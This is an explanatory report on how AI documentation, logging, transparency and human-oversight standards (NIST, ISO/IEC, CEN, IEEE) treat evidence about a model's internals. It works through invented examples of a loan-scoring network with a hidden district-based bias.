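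Unlike ISO/IEC 12792, the draft contains "shall" rules that someone can check a document against. If a document includes one of the template's fields, the content has to match the field's description. Information that belongs in a field has to appear there, and every required field has to be filled in.

But the templates require very few fields. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) had asked reviewers which parts of the templates should be requirements, recommendations or only suggestions. In the July draft, the basic model template has eight main fields and requires only the one that identifies the model, so a document with little more than a name and version number could conform. A more detailed default "profile" adds requirements such as a short description and, in many cases, the licence terms. For models, information on training and evaluation is still only recommended. The default profile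 for datasets is stricter and requires information on what the dataset contains and how it was built.

The default profile for models also has an optional field called "Explainability and Interpretability", which covers "any efforts" to make the model's outputs understandable to humans. A developer whose efforts failed could still fill it in truthfully by describing them. The field would be more informative if it also covered what the efforts had found. Accuracy is formally only a recommendation, since documents "should" contain factual, evidence-based information, although an auditor could argue that a false entry does not match its field's description. The draft also recommends leaving out proprietary information.

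Amironesei and Dunietz chose this flexibility on purpose, because the templates have to suit every kind of model. Anyone can write a stricter profile, and a certification scheme can turn recommendations into requirements. A profile for hiring could make evaluation and explainability compulsory. A statement of conformity has to specify which profile it refers to, or that it refers only to the basic templates, so it makes sense for buyers to read that part first.

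The draft doesn't cover the documentation of whole systems because NIST considers practice at that level less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had asked for clearer system-level guidance in response to the 2025 outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The gap matters for the hiring tool because an unfair result could come from a cut-off score set by the client, which appears in neither model's documentation. ISO/IEC 12792 does have a system level, so a company could use it alongside the NIST draft.

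### Auditing the paperwork

The best argument for documentation is that people can check much of it with little effort, and far faster than they could study the internals of every hiring tool on the market. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the Act's transparency duties into checks such as whether a standardised model card exists and whether datasheets on the training data are accessible. *MÖVE* scores models' documentation against a matrix derived from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. *Compliance Cards* (2024) proposes machine-readable documents for models and datasets, so that software can analyse a provider's compliance in real time, even when a system's parts come from several suppliers.

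Documents also commit a company to specific claims. If the hiring company states that its 40,000 applications date from 2019 to 2024, an auditor can check those dates against the files, and a client who later finds that they were wrong can complain about a specific false statement.

The objection is that a company can fully document a model that nobody understands. Suppose the ranking model has learned to mark down applicants with a gap of a year or more in their CVs, because past recruiters did so. This hurts many parents who took time off to look after children. The company never chose the rule and does not know about it, so it could truthfully fill in every element of ISO/IEC 12792 and every field of NIST's templates without disclosing the rule.

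This is a serious objection to treating a full set of documents as proof that somebody understands the model, but a much weaker one to requiring the documents. An auditor would learn from the dataset entry that the model was trained on recruiters' past decisions, which is a good reason to look for their prejudices. She could then find the rule, which the documents don't reveal, by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap and checking whether the scores change.

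The law may allow an auditor to ask for more. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), an analysis of the proposed AI Act, notes that providers' technical documentation had to include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and the key design choices. The company can describe its design choices from its own records. "General logic" is more ambiguous. It could mean how the company trained the ranking model or what rules the model learned, and only the second would cover the career gaps. A contract could resolve the ambiguity by requiring the company to list the factors known to change the score, the test that established each one, and what it has not tested.

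## European standards on logging, transparency and human oversight

A contract can settle what "general logic" means for one buyer, but the Commission wants harmonised standards to supply that sort of detail for all high-risk systems sold in the EU. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is drafting a series for this purpose, prEN 18229, *AI trustworthiness framework* ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), with separate parts on logging, transparency and human oversight. In early December 2026 all three were still drafts, and the Commission had cited none of them in the Official Journal.

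### How one project became three

JTC 21 initially planned a single document, a framework of terms and high-level requirements with a method for adapting them to particular sectors. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the German institute's project register, dates the start of the project to 9 April 2024. National experts received a working draft that November and had four weeks to comment, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024).

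In May 2025, a separate project for accuracy and robustness began as Part 2. Logging, transparency and human oversight stayed together in Part 1 until at least February 2026. By then the working group had sent its version of Part 1 to the Commission, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation produces for a JTC 21 task group. In March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the Serbian standards institute, announced a new Part 3 on "transparency and human oversight". By the summer, Part 3 covered only human oversight, and transparency had become Part 2, the number previously used for accuracy and robustness. A reference to "18229-2" may therefore mean either document, and the title shows which.

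The notices give no reason for the split, but criticism from the European Commission may have contributed. In February 2025 the Commission had reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts for the AI Act and criticised their structure, their scope, the level of detail in their requirements, and how they fitted together. Splitting the document also let the logging text go ahead without waiting for the rest.

| Part | Subject | Stage by December 2026 |
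|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Public enquiry began on 28 May 2026; CEN plans to publish on 30 May 2027 |
| 2 | Transparency | Still a draft on 3 November 2026 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Out for comment in Britain from 30 July and in Germany from 7 August to 7 October |

In a public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments on a draft and vote on it.

Part 1 supports Article 12 of the AI Act, on record keeping; Part 2 supports Article 13, on transparency towards deployers (the organisations that use a system, such as the bank); and Part 3 supports Article 14, on human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission then proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained that, under the proposal, companies would have to apply the high-risk rules only once the necessary standards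 and support tools were in place. The Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

If CEN keeps to its date for Part 1, providers will have about six months with the final text before the first deadline. For part of that time, they may not know whether the Commission will cite it, since the Commission cited EN 18286, on quality management, three months after its adoption.

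### What a provider would have to log

The enquiry draft of Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* requires providers to build systems that can record events automatically throughout their life cycle. The logs must help people notice when a system may be presenting a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer after the sale.

The draft defines an event as a "change of states of any type" or of circumstances. Examples include a new sensor reading, a drop in prediction accuracy, and a change in security status. An expected change that fails to happen also counts. If the bank's loan-scoring network receives new credit records every night, their failure to arrive one night is an event.

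The provider then has to decide how much traceability the system needs, based on the harm it could do. The first question in the draft's table is whether any of that harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. The bank can correct many wrong refusals within weeks, but a patient may not discover for years that a diagnostic system missed a tumour, so the hospital's logs would have to last much longer.

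DIN publishes the full contents list. Clauses on storage, retention, protection and privacy follow the general rules, and later clauses cover the events to log for each purpose. The provider also has to keep reassessing which events to log. Logs from remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist, also have to cover periods of use, input data and the people who reviewed the results.

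Much of the technical detail is in a second document, the AI system logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, which Part 1 lists as a normative reference. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international text supplies the technical specification, while the European one fits it to the AI Act. CEN and ISO have cooperated in this way since 1991 to avoid developing the same standard twice.

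| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Common capabilities and requirements for logging in AI systems | What providers have to log for the purposes of the AI Act |
| When to log | Triggers from operation, automated monitoring and human oversight | Events linked to hazards, substantial modifications and monitoring |
| Content of an entry | Required and recommended information, with an example data structure | Relies partly on ISO/IEC 24970 |
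| Handling of logs | Access for third parties, users and providers | Retention, protection and privacy |
| Stage in June 2026 | Final draft | Public enquiry |

The logging triggers in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the previous draft of 24970, include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, unwanted bias and model drift, which is a gradual change in how well a model fits its data. According to the introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and logging adds cost and can slow a system down. The European clause on continual reassessment looks like a reasonable way to handle not knowing in advance what to log.

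### Events or reasons?

The public text of both documents is about events. It has no heading for the reasons behind a decision, which IEEE 7001 requires at level 4 of its scale for accident investigators. The free sample of ISO/IEC 24970 ends before the clause on required information, so the full standard may include a field for reasons.

CEN's definition of traceability also suggests that the reasons for a system's decisions are not the main concern. For Article 12, traceability means that the logs let an authority or provider reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An auditor could confirm both for the loan network without learning why it rejected anybody. The "causal chain analysis" mentioned in the draft concerns how one event caused another, such as whether missing credit records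 on Monday caused a jump in rejections on Tuesday.

The definition of an event is broad enough to cover changes inside a network, or the output of a tool that analyses those changes, but the public text does not require providers to log either.

An event log can still help an auditor work out the reasons for a decision herself. If the log records an applicant's inputs and the version of the network that scored them, she can repeat the postcode test on that decision, as long as the provider has kept that version. Privacy measures could also prevent the test. Both drafts define a process for removing identifying details from data, and a provider that deleted addresses from the log might delete the one input she needs to vary.

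### Instructions for use, and explainability

Much less is public about Part 2. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives only its scope, which covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for transparency in any sector. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the legal duty that the draft supports. That duty centres on the instructions for use, which must be concise, complete, correct, clear and suited to the deployer's skills. The right-hand column below is an invented example.

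| Content under Article 13 | What the supplier of the loan network might write |
|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | The supplier's name and address |
| Characteristics, capabilities and limitations | The score estimates the risk of default within two years and is less reliable for self-employed applicants |
| Predetermined changes, if any | The supplier retrains the network every January |
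| Human oversight measures | A loan officer reviews every score between 560 and 620 |
| Operational requirements and maintenance | The server needed, and how often to check the data feeds |
| Logging mechanisms | What the log records and how to retrieve it |

Parts 1 and 3 each have their own subclause on instructions for use, so a provider would have to combine material from all three parts. An auditor can check most of this material, for instance by comparing the stated weakness on self-employed applicants with test results, or by asking whether anyone reviews the borderline scores.

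VDE says explainability supports transparency by making a system's decision-making understandable to deployers. It does not report any explainability requirement in the draft, and the published scope does not mention one. The instructions in the table would help the bank, but they do not include the factors that drive a score.

VDE takes its definitions from ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, the guide for software testers, which defines transparency as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". Unlike the definition in ISO/IEC 12792, this one does not require the information to be appropriate for its recipients. If Part 2 does not make clear which definition it uses, two providers could prepare quite different documents and both call them transparent.

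### Human oversight in Part 3

VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) describes the aims of oversight under Article 14. The people overseeing a system should understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its outputs correctly and avoid relying on it too much. They should also be able to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system.

The contents list for the German edition of Part 3, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), follows these aims closely. A provider would first identify what could go wrong, then work out how quickly a person would have to react, and choose and document suitable measures. The draft groups the measures by timing, depending on whether a person reviews decisions afterwards, intervenes when an alert sounds, or watches continuously. Later review may be enough for most loan decisions, but it would not prevent a machine from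 crushing someone's hand. Another subclause covers cases where nobody could react in time.

The provider would also build functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for putting the system into a safe state, all of which are easy to audit.

### Clause 5.6: interpretation tools

Clause 5.6, "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", is the part of the series closest to explainability. It has one subclause on support for interpreting outputs and one on training material, both for "designated persons", the people assigned to oversee the system. The clause is short. In the German edition, it starts on page 21 and the next clause starts on page 22.

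A tool can help people interpret a network's output without explaining how the network works. Suppose a loan officer sees a score of 580. A chart showing that about one in eight applicants with this score defaults would help her interpret it, and the bank could check the chart against repayment records. A panel listing existing debts as the main factor would make a much stronger claim, which the bank could not test with those records.

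Judging by its headings, the draft calls for support for the person overseeing the system, but not for a faithful account of the model. No heading mentions faithfulness, correctness or validation of the tool. The wording of the clause is not public and could contain such a condition.

An auditor could argue that a false explanation does not count as "support". If the postcode drove the score but the explanation cited debts, an officer would be more likely to approve a discriminatory rejection, which is the kind of mistake oversight should catch. This seems a fair reading of the word. But a supplier could reply that its panel is clear and that the officers like it and have all been trained. Without an explicit requirement and a test, the result would depend on the assessor.

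### Clause 5.5: testing for automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats awareness of this tendency as one component of effective oversight, along with a proper understanding of the system's capacities and limitations.

Clause 5.5 has a subclause on awareness and another on testing. The testing subclause matters more, because a person can know about automation bias and still have it. The headings do not show who must run the test, on whom, or what result would count as a failure.

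To test the loan network, the provider might recruit 60 loan officers and pick 100 past applications, including 20 that the network got wrong (the numbers are invented). It would then divide the officers into three equal groups.

1. The first group decides without seeing the network's recommendations, and gets 5 of the 20 difficult cases wrong on average.
2. The second group sees the recommendations and gets 12 wrong. The 7 extra mistakes measure how far the network pulls people into error.
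3. The third group also sees the explanation panel. If it gets 15 wrong, the panel has made oversight worse, however clear the officers find it. If it gets 8 wrong, the panel helps.

This kind of test could catch some unfaithful explanations that clause 5.6 would allow, and it needs no access to the network's internals. However, a good result would not prove that the explanations were faithful, because a panel could produce the same improvement merely by making officers slow down and reread the application.

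The test would also have to satisfy the European Commission, which uses a checklist to decide whether it can cite a standard. According to the Commission, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible. Results from experiments with people depend on who takes part, so a usable clause would have to specify the participants, the cases and a pass mark. Clause 5.5 shares a single page with the start of 5.6, which leaves little room for that detail. In the checklist, the Commission also prefers requirements on a product's design and properties to requirements on the competence of the companies involved. It is unclear how training material or the draft's "manual reviewer competency requirements" fit that preference.

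### Who writes the drafts, and how openly

The public cannot follow the meetings in which experts decide questions such as whether an explanation has to be faithful. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman about this. It said that large technology companies dominated JTC 21, that outsiders could not find out who the experts worked for, and that the minutes were secret. It wanted the Commission to impose rules like those it has for its own expert groups, and it wanted consultants to have to name their clients.

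The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. Her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, pointed out that the standards bodies would make not only technical choices but also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. The Commission had told the complainant that it was not responsible for what the bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with recent judgments by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

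The European Commission replied in February 2026. It accepted the duty to monitor and said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, but maintained that the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. It could not release the experts' affiliations because it did not have them, as the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. On minutes and drafts, it argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing preparatory papers before then would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

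On this view, the public's right to read a standard is strongest after people can no longer influence its wording. The Commission responds that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. That is a real opportunity, but by then the committee has settled most of the text, and commenters have to obtain the draft. DIN sells Part 3 from 105.20 euros.

The Commission also disputed the charge of industry dominance, citing a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. ETUC reports that 146 of the 195 eligible people answered the survey, and cautions that they may not be representative. If the majority was narrow, the 49 who did not answer could reverse it. The category "independents" might also include consultants, and the complainant wanted to know who their clients were. The Commission added that industry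 has the necessary expertise and will be the main user of the standards. This is true but does not explain why affiliations should be secret.

Groups representing small firms, consumers, trade unions and environmental interests take part in the standards work with EU funding. Small Business Standards chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. The environmental group seems mainly to follow the work without joining the technical discussions.

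CEN and CENELEC gave the Commission a summary of their transparency practices to attach to its reply. Under their internal rules, working documents should not go outside the bodies involved. Their code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing who said what without consent, unless it is in the official minutes. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* refers the public to the inclusiveness newsletters, which report the progress of each draft but not the arguments over its content.

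Experts may find it easier to change their minds in private, which is a reason to keep their discussions confidential but a weaker reason to hide who employs them. In April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission again, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the Court had recognised a public interest in access to finished standards but had not decided whether that interest extended to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

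The inquiry closed on 25 November 2026, and the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026) lists the outcome as no maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman nevertheless announced the request for more transparency in the drafting. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether the membership of JTC 21 is balanced, which outsiders still cannot check without the experts' affiliations.

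## What auditors and certifiers can accept as evidence

Companies can already get their AI certified through several programmes without waiting for the European drafts. But in each programme, an assessor can usually complete the assessment without studying what a model computes.

### Certifying the organisation

The best-known certification programme uses ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. It requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA in 2026, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate holders. The certificates held by AWS, Google and Microsoft cover only parts of their AI operations. Bologa calls the standard AI's "first global trust mark" but points out that a certificate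 does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that Gemini is free from bias.

There seems to be no official worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The 2024 edition of ISO's annual certificate survey covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, according to the summary in GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025).

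In January 2026, the UK's accreditation service accredited BSI, the first body under its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI now has American and Dutch accreditations too. By September, the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certifiers (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*). The Estonian standards body EVS notes that ISO/IEC 42001 is also a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001. That status does not give a company a presumption that it complies with the AI Act.

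### What the certifier's auditors have to know

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which contains the rules for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditors can use it to judge whether a certifier is competent.

Each auditor needs education or training equivalent to a university degree, four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of work connected with AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems, and recent practice in auditing a management system, such as one for information security. That practice must include reviewing documents and risk assessments, checking that the organisation has implemented its procedures, and writing reports.

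The audit team as a whole must know about algorithms, machine learning, data quality and bias, so it should be able to follow a report on a model's internals, but it doesn't have to be able to produce one. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to "the appropriate elements of the AIMS" (the AI management system). If a neural network used for loan decisions discriminated, the auditors might trace the problem to a retraining procedure with no check for bias, but they wouldn't have to find the part of the network responsible.

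The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label products. However, ISO lets a separate product certification scheme reuse the management certificate to avoid repeating tests. The certificate must also identify the version of the company's "statement of applicability", a list of the controls the company has chosen to apply. A buyer who wants to know what the certificate covers could start by asking for that list.

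### The European quality standard

EN 18286:2026 also covers an organisation, namely the provider of an AI system. The public sample in CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) comes from the October 2025 draft, so the final wording may differ. In that draft, "quality" means meeting the legal requirements, whereas ISO 9001 uses the word more broadly to include customers' expectations.

The provider needs a written strategy for complying with each of the AI Act's essential requirements, including transparency and human oversight. It can choose among four approaches or combine them:

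- harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal
- common specifications that the EU has adopted in an implementing act
- other standards
- other technical specifications or solutions, including its own

A supplier can also develop its own solution. CEN gives the example of a maker of fall detectors that does this after an in-depth risk assessment. The Commission has not yet cited a standard on transparency, so the supplier of a neural network for loan decisions cannot rely on a cited standard for that requirement. It could instead develop its own solution that includes an analysis of the network's internals.

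The draft defines verification as confirming "through the provision of objective evidence" that a system meets specified requirements. The evidence can come from inspection, tests, alternative calculations or a review of documents. For risks to fundamental rights, the draft also suggests consulting affected groups and having a team of independent experts review the system. The list doesn't mention evidence from a model's internals, though it doesn't rule it out. CEN and CENELEC published the standard only in July 2026, according to CEPA, so it is too early for adoption figures.

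### IEEE's certificate for products

CertifAIEd comes closer to certifying an AI system. An organisation and IEEE's authorised experts first agree on the scope, then assess the ethical risks and choose the relevant criteria. The experts evaluate it against those criteria, and IEEE issues a certificate and a mark if the system passes. The programme covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy.

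The transparency criteria have three levels of detail, and IEEE (2022) has published the top level. The document states that it "is NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". Meeting the criteria therefore does not by itself mean that a system complies with IEEE 7001, although Eleanor Watson chaired the group behind the criteria and co-wrote the 2021 paper on that standard.

One group of criteria concerns confidence in a system's behaviour. The developer must design the system to behave predictably, log its outcome for every input, and record deviations. The evidence consists of user manuals, accuracy figures, logs and audit reports. Other criteria require organisation charts, design specifications, and interviews with employees and business partners. One item of evidence is the absence of court cases about the product's transparency, which is easy to show for a product that has not yet been used. Assessors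 score the evidence from 1 to 5, and 3 is normally a pass. None of the published items requires access to the weights or an analysis of internals, though the more detailed levels could require them.

Under IEEE's rule, organisations "shall not" use trade secrets as a basis for minimising or avoiding transparency. This is much stricter than ISO/IEC 12792, which makes an exception for proprietary code. But the evidence for compliance is a document in which the company explains its own compromises, so the assessor may never see what the company withheld.

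Most adoption figures for CertifAIEd are counts of assessors. An undated IEEE announcement, published by Silicon Canals as *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0 for the Assessment*, reported 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries. By July 2026, IEEE's public list had about 300 names. IEEE says Vienna was the first city to earn the mark.

IEEE also has a lighter mark, "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". A licensed assessor carries out a basic review, and the company pays $499 a year for a place in a public register. IEEE says these reviews do not meet the requirements for certification, but a buyer who sees only the logo could easily confuse the two marks.

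| Programme | Documents | Processes | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, audited under ISO/IEC 42006 | Yes | Yes, these are the main subject | Not required |
| EN 18286 | Yes | Yes, these are the main subject | Through the provider's own verification |
| CertifAIEd, published transparency criteria | Yes | Yes | Accuracy and logged outcomes, but not internals |

### An invented finding

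Suppose the supplier of the loan network has removed postcodes from the data, along with everything calculated from them. Analysts with access to the weights then record the network's internal activity while it scores 1,000 past applications. They find a feature (a learned internal pattern) that is strong for applicants from a few poor districts. The network seems to infer the district from each applicant's employer and bank branch.

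The analysts switch the feature off by setting its activity to zero, then rerun the same 1,000 applications. The network had rejected 400 of them. With the feature off, 110 of those rejections become approvals and 10 approvals become rejections, so 120 decisions change.

The supplier could truthfully report that the feature affects 12% of decisions. But 110 of the 400 rejections, or 27.5%, depended on it, and that figure matters more to a rejected applicant. Suppliers therefore need to state which group of decisions a percentage is based on.

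An auditor without access to the network's internals could not have found this by swapping postcodes, because the network no longer receives them. She might have found it by swapping employers and branches, but only if she had thought to try that combination.

Assume for now that the experiment is sound. The table shows how the four main texts would treat it.

| Text | Would the finding be required? | Would it be accepted? |
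|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | No, though level 4 for accident investigators comes close | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | No | Yes, as a rationale |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | No | It has no obvious place and is largely irrelevant |
| prEN 18229-3 | Not judging by the headings | Probably, as support for a person overseeing the system |

### The finding under IEEE 7001

The draft of IEEE 7001 lets designers choose how to provide transparency. The sample assessment by Winfield and colleagues has a column headed "Evidenced by", which could hold either a reference to a user manual or a report on the experiment.

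The finding would be most useful at level 4 for investigators, which requires the system to log the reasons for its high-level decisions. A neural network has no written rule to log, but the supplier could record how strong the district feature was each time the network scored an applicant. That record would show only part of the reason for a decision, but far more than a log of inputs and outputs does. A supplier can avoid this work by claiming a lower level.

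At the higher levels for certifiers, the supplier may have to provide everything needed to repeat its verification and validation. If the supplier used the switching-off experiment to validate the network, a certifier could ask for the materials to run it again. A supplier that had never examined the network's internal workings would have no such materials.

The finding could also count against a supplier, because the draft requires honest information. A supplier that knows about the district feature would hardly be honest in telling those 110 applicants that only their debts mattered.

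### The finding under TS 6254

ISO defines a post hoc explanation as one built by analysing a model "after it has been trained or developed". The definition applies whether or not the analyst looks inside the model. LIME, which only submits altered inputs and collects the outputs, produces post hoc explanations. An explanation based on the district feature would also be post hoc, although analysts had to read and change the network's internal activity to find that feature.

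This may surprise interpretability researchers, some of whom contrast their work with post hoc methods because it examines the mechanism. The category is harmless as long as readers do not treat it as a measure of quality. Because a "post hoc explanation" may or may not examine the model's internals, a buyer who asks for one has to specify separately whether the supplier must examine them.

ISO's catalogue lists ablation, the removal of an input or a component, under empirical analysis instead of post hoc methods. The switching-off experiment could therefore be an empirical method, while the explanation that the analysts write from it is post hoc by definition. This difference does not seem to matter, because TS 6254 does not rank the families of methods.

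A rationale for a single decision names one or more causes "as having affected the decision process". One way to test such a causal claim is to switch off the named cause and see whether the decision changes. For each of the 110 applicants, the analysts can say that the network would have approved the application without the district feature. A correlation between district and rejection would be much weaker evidence, since people in those districts might have larger debts.

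The definition of a cause also fits internal findings well, because it includes a system's analysis of a factor and the presence or absence of a step in the decision process. A factor is any characteristic that the process considers and that can affect the decision, so a district inferred during the process should qualify, even if the supplier objects that district is not an input.

An explanation has to be in a form that humans can understand, so a list of the feature's activity values would not be one. Most applicants could follow an explanation such as "The network inferred that you live in district A, and would otherwise have approved your loan."

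### Dispositions that have not yet shown

ISO defines behaviour to include statistical properties of all of a system's decisions, "including future decisions". A rationale for a system in general can likewise identify causes that can affect its future behaviour.

Suppose the analysts find a second feature that is active only for loans above 500,000 euros. The bank has never offered such a loan, so no past decision involves the feature. But when the analysts submit invented applications for loans of that size, the network approves all of them, even for applicants with no income. When they switch the feature off, the network rejects the applicants with no income. Under TS 6254, the analysts could present these results as a rationale for how the network would behave, before the bank loses any money.

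This is probably the most useful part of the wording for people who study a system's internals. Testing past cases shows what the system has done, and an analyst who knows about a dormant feature can work out which new cases to test.

There are two limits. Behaviour must be an "observable effect" of the decision process, so an internal pattern that could never affect anything observable would not count. A supplier could also dispute the explanation's behavioural accuracy, because the analysts' tests provide the only decisions to compare it with until the bank receives a large application.

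### The finding under ISO/IEC 12792 and prEN 18229-3

The nearest headings in ISO/IEC 12792 cover the features extracted from input data and the system's functional limitations. A company could record the district feature under either, but the standard gives it little reason to do the analysis first. The standard's discussion of access to internal elements might help an auditor ask for the weights, but it doesn't give her a right to them.

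The finding fits most naturally under clause 5.6 of the European draft on human oversight, which covers tools that help people interpret a system's outputs. The supplier could show loan officers a warning whenever the district feature pushed a score below the cut-off, which would give them a concrete reason to override the network. The supplier could also check whether an existing explanation panel mentions district in the 110 cases.

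Under the management standards, the finding would be evidence of how the company handles problems. An auditor under ISO/IEC 42001 could ask whether the company recorded the problem, assessed the risk and responded. The auditor would fault a company that filed the analysts' report and did nothing, but might find no fault with one that never commissioned a report.

### The case that the texts are open to such evidence

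None of the public clauses rules out findings about a model's internals, and some of the definitions fit such findings closely. The texts can be read in three ways. On the most favourable reading, an analyst can use these findings now. She can call the district finding a rationale under TS 6254, submit it as evidence in an IEEE 7001 assessment, and include it in a provider's own technical solution under EN 18286. Her technique does not have to be listed in TS 6254's catalogue.

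Such findings also suit two of the objectives in TS 6254: finding the causes of an incorrect decision and checking that a decision was made for the right reasons.

The wording supports this reading. But TS 6254 gives guidance without pass/fail criteria, so "accepted" means only that a supplier may describe its finding in the specification's terms, and a certifier has nothing to decide. Acceptance matters more in practice under EN 18286, because the provider's chosen approach has to satisfy a legal requirement, but the assessor would still need a way to judge the quality of the analysis.

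### The case that they give nobody a reason to pay for it

A supplier that accepts all of this might still decide not to pay for a search for the district feature. The search takes specialists, computing time and access to the network, and the supplier may dislike the results. A justification also counts as an explanation under TS 6254, and a short rule about debts that matches most rejections is cheap to produce.

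The other texts barely change this calculation. IEEE 7001 has a very low minimum for compliance, and CertifAIEd's published transparency criteria can be met with manuals, logs and interviews. TS 6254 allows explanations for end users to favour comprehension over faithfulness.

Some rules even give a company a reason not to look for problems. IEEE requires a duty holder to log all behaviour that may affect third parties and not to try to cover it up. This is a good rule, but it burdens companies that have found something the most, because a supplier that never searches for a district feature has nothing to log.

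The standards' wording partly conflicts with this reading. A supplier whose stated objective is to show that a decision had the right reasons needs a rationale, because a justification cannot show this. Level 4 for investigators requires the actual reasons. A supplier may also have motives outside any standard, such as fear of a discrimination lawsuit or a customer's insistence. But in each case, the supplier or its customer makes the choice. Based on the public text, this reading describes the standards better than the other two do.

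### The case that practice shuts it out

An auditor may not be able to use such a finding without an audience that can understand it, access to the model, and people with the skills to check it. Any of these could be missing.

The audience requirement is the weakest of the three obstacles. ISO requires that "a given human audience" be able to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, but that audience can be an engineer or an auditor. A specialist's understanding of the district feature satisfies the definition, even if the applicant could not follow the experiment. A program that monitors the network's internals and blocks suspicious decisions without any person understanding why could be a valuable safeguard, but on its own it would not make the system explainable under this definition.

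Before an audit under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must ask the client whether it will withhold any relevant information as confidential. ISO gives source code and raw data as examples. The certifier then has to decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without this information. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the client grants access.

How powerful this right is depends on what the certifier is auditing. An auditor can check that a company assesses risks and keeps records without seeing a model's weights, so she would seldom have grounds to stop the audit. The examples don't include weights either, although the list is not exhaustive. Source code alone would not be enough for the switching-off experiment, because the analyst needs a working copy of the trained network, or an interface that lets her read and change its activity while it runs.

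The skills required of auditors also fit this kind of audit. An auditor could meet the requirement for one year of experience related to AI systems by having written policies for their use. The certifier can add an individual outside expert to the team to supply missing technical expertise. But ISO does not permit outsourcing within the scope of this certification, which seems to rule out hiring an interpretability company to do the analysis. The supplier could hire that company and give the auditor its report, but the auditor would then be relying on evidence that an interested party had paid for.

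A certifier who found the district feature could report it but could not recommend a specific way to remove it. To keep certifiers impartial, ISO forbids them to consult for the companies they certify.

This reading is therefore right about most management-system audits, which seldom cover internals. It is weaker for product assessments, because an assessor can cite either CertifAIEd's rule on trade secrets or the higher certifier levels of IEEE 7001 to argue for more access. It is wrong if taken to mean that the definitions themselves exclude such evidence.

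### What standards writers and auditors have said

Winfield and colleagues come closest to discussing the issue. They describe neural networks as a challenge to explainability "(at least), if not necessarily to transparency in general". In their terms, explainability is for non-experts, so experts may still be able to learn something from a network that the public cannot understand. They also stress that explaining a system's actions does not necessarily make them completely transparent. They say transparency for certifiers matters because it exposes how a system makes decisions, but the evidence they list for it is mostly documents, code, test materials and training data.

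The CertifAIEd criteria state that certification "cannot cover every potential eventuality" and can drift from best practice unless someone updates it. Later versions of the criteria could therefore accept evidence about a system's internals.

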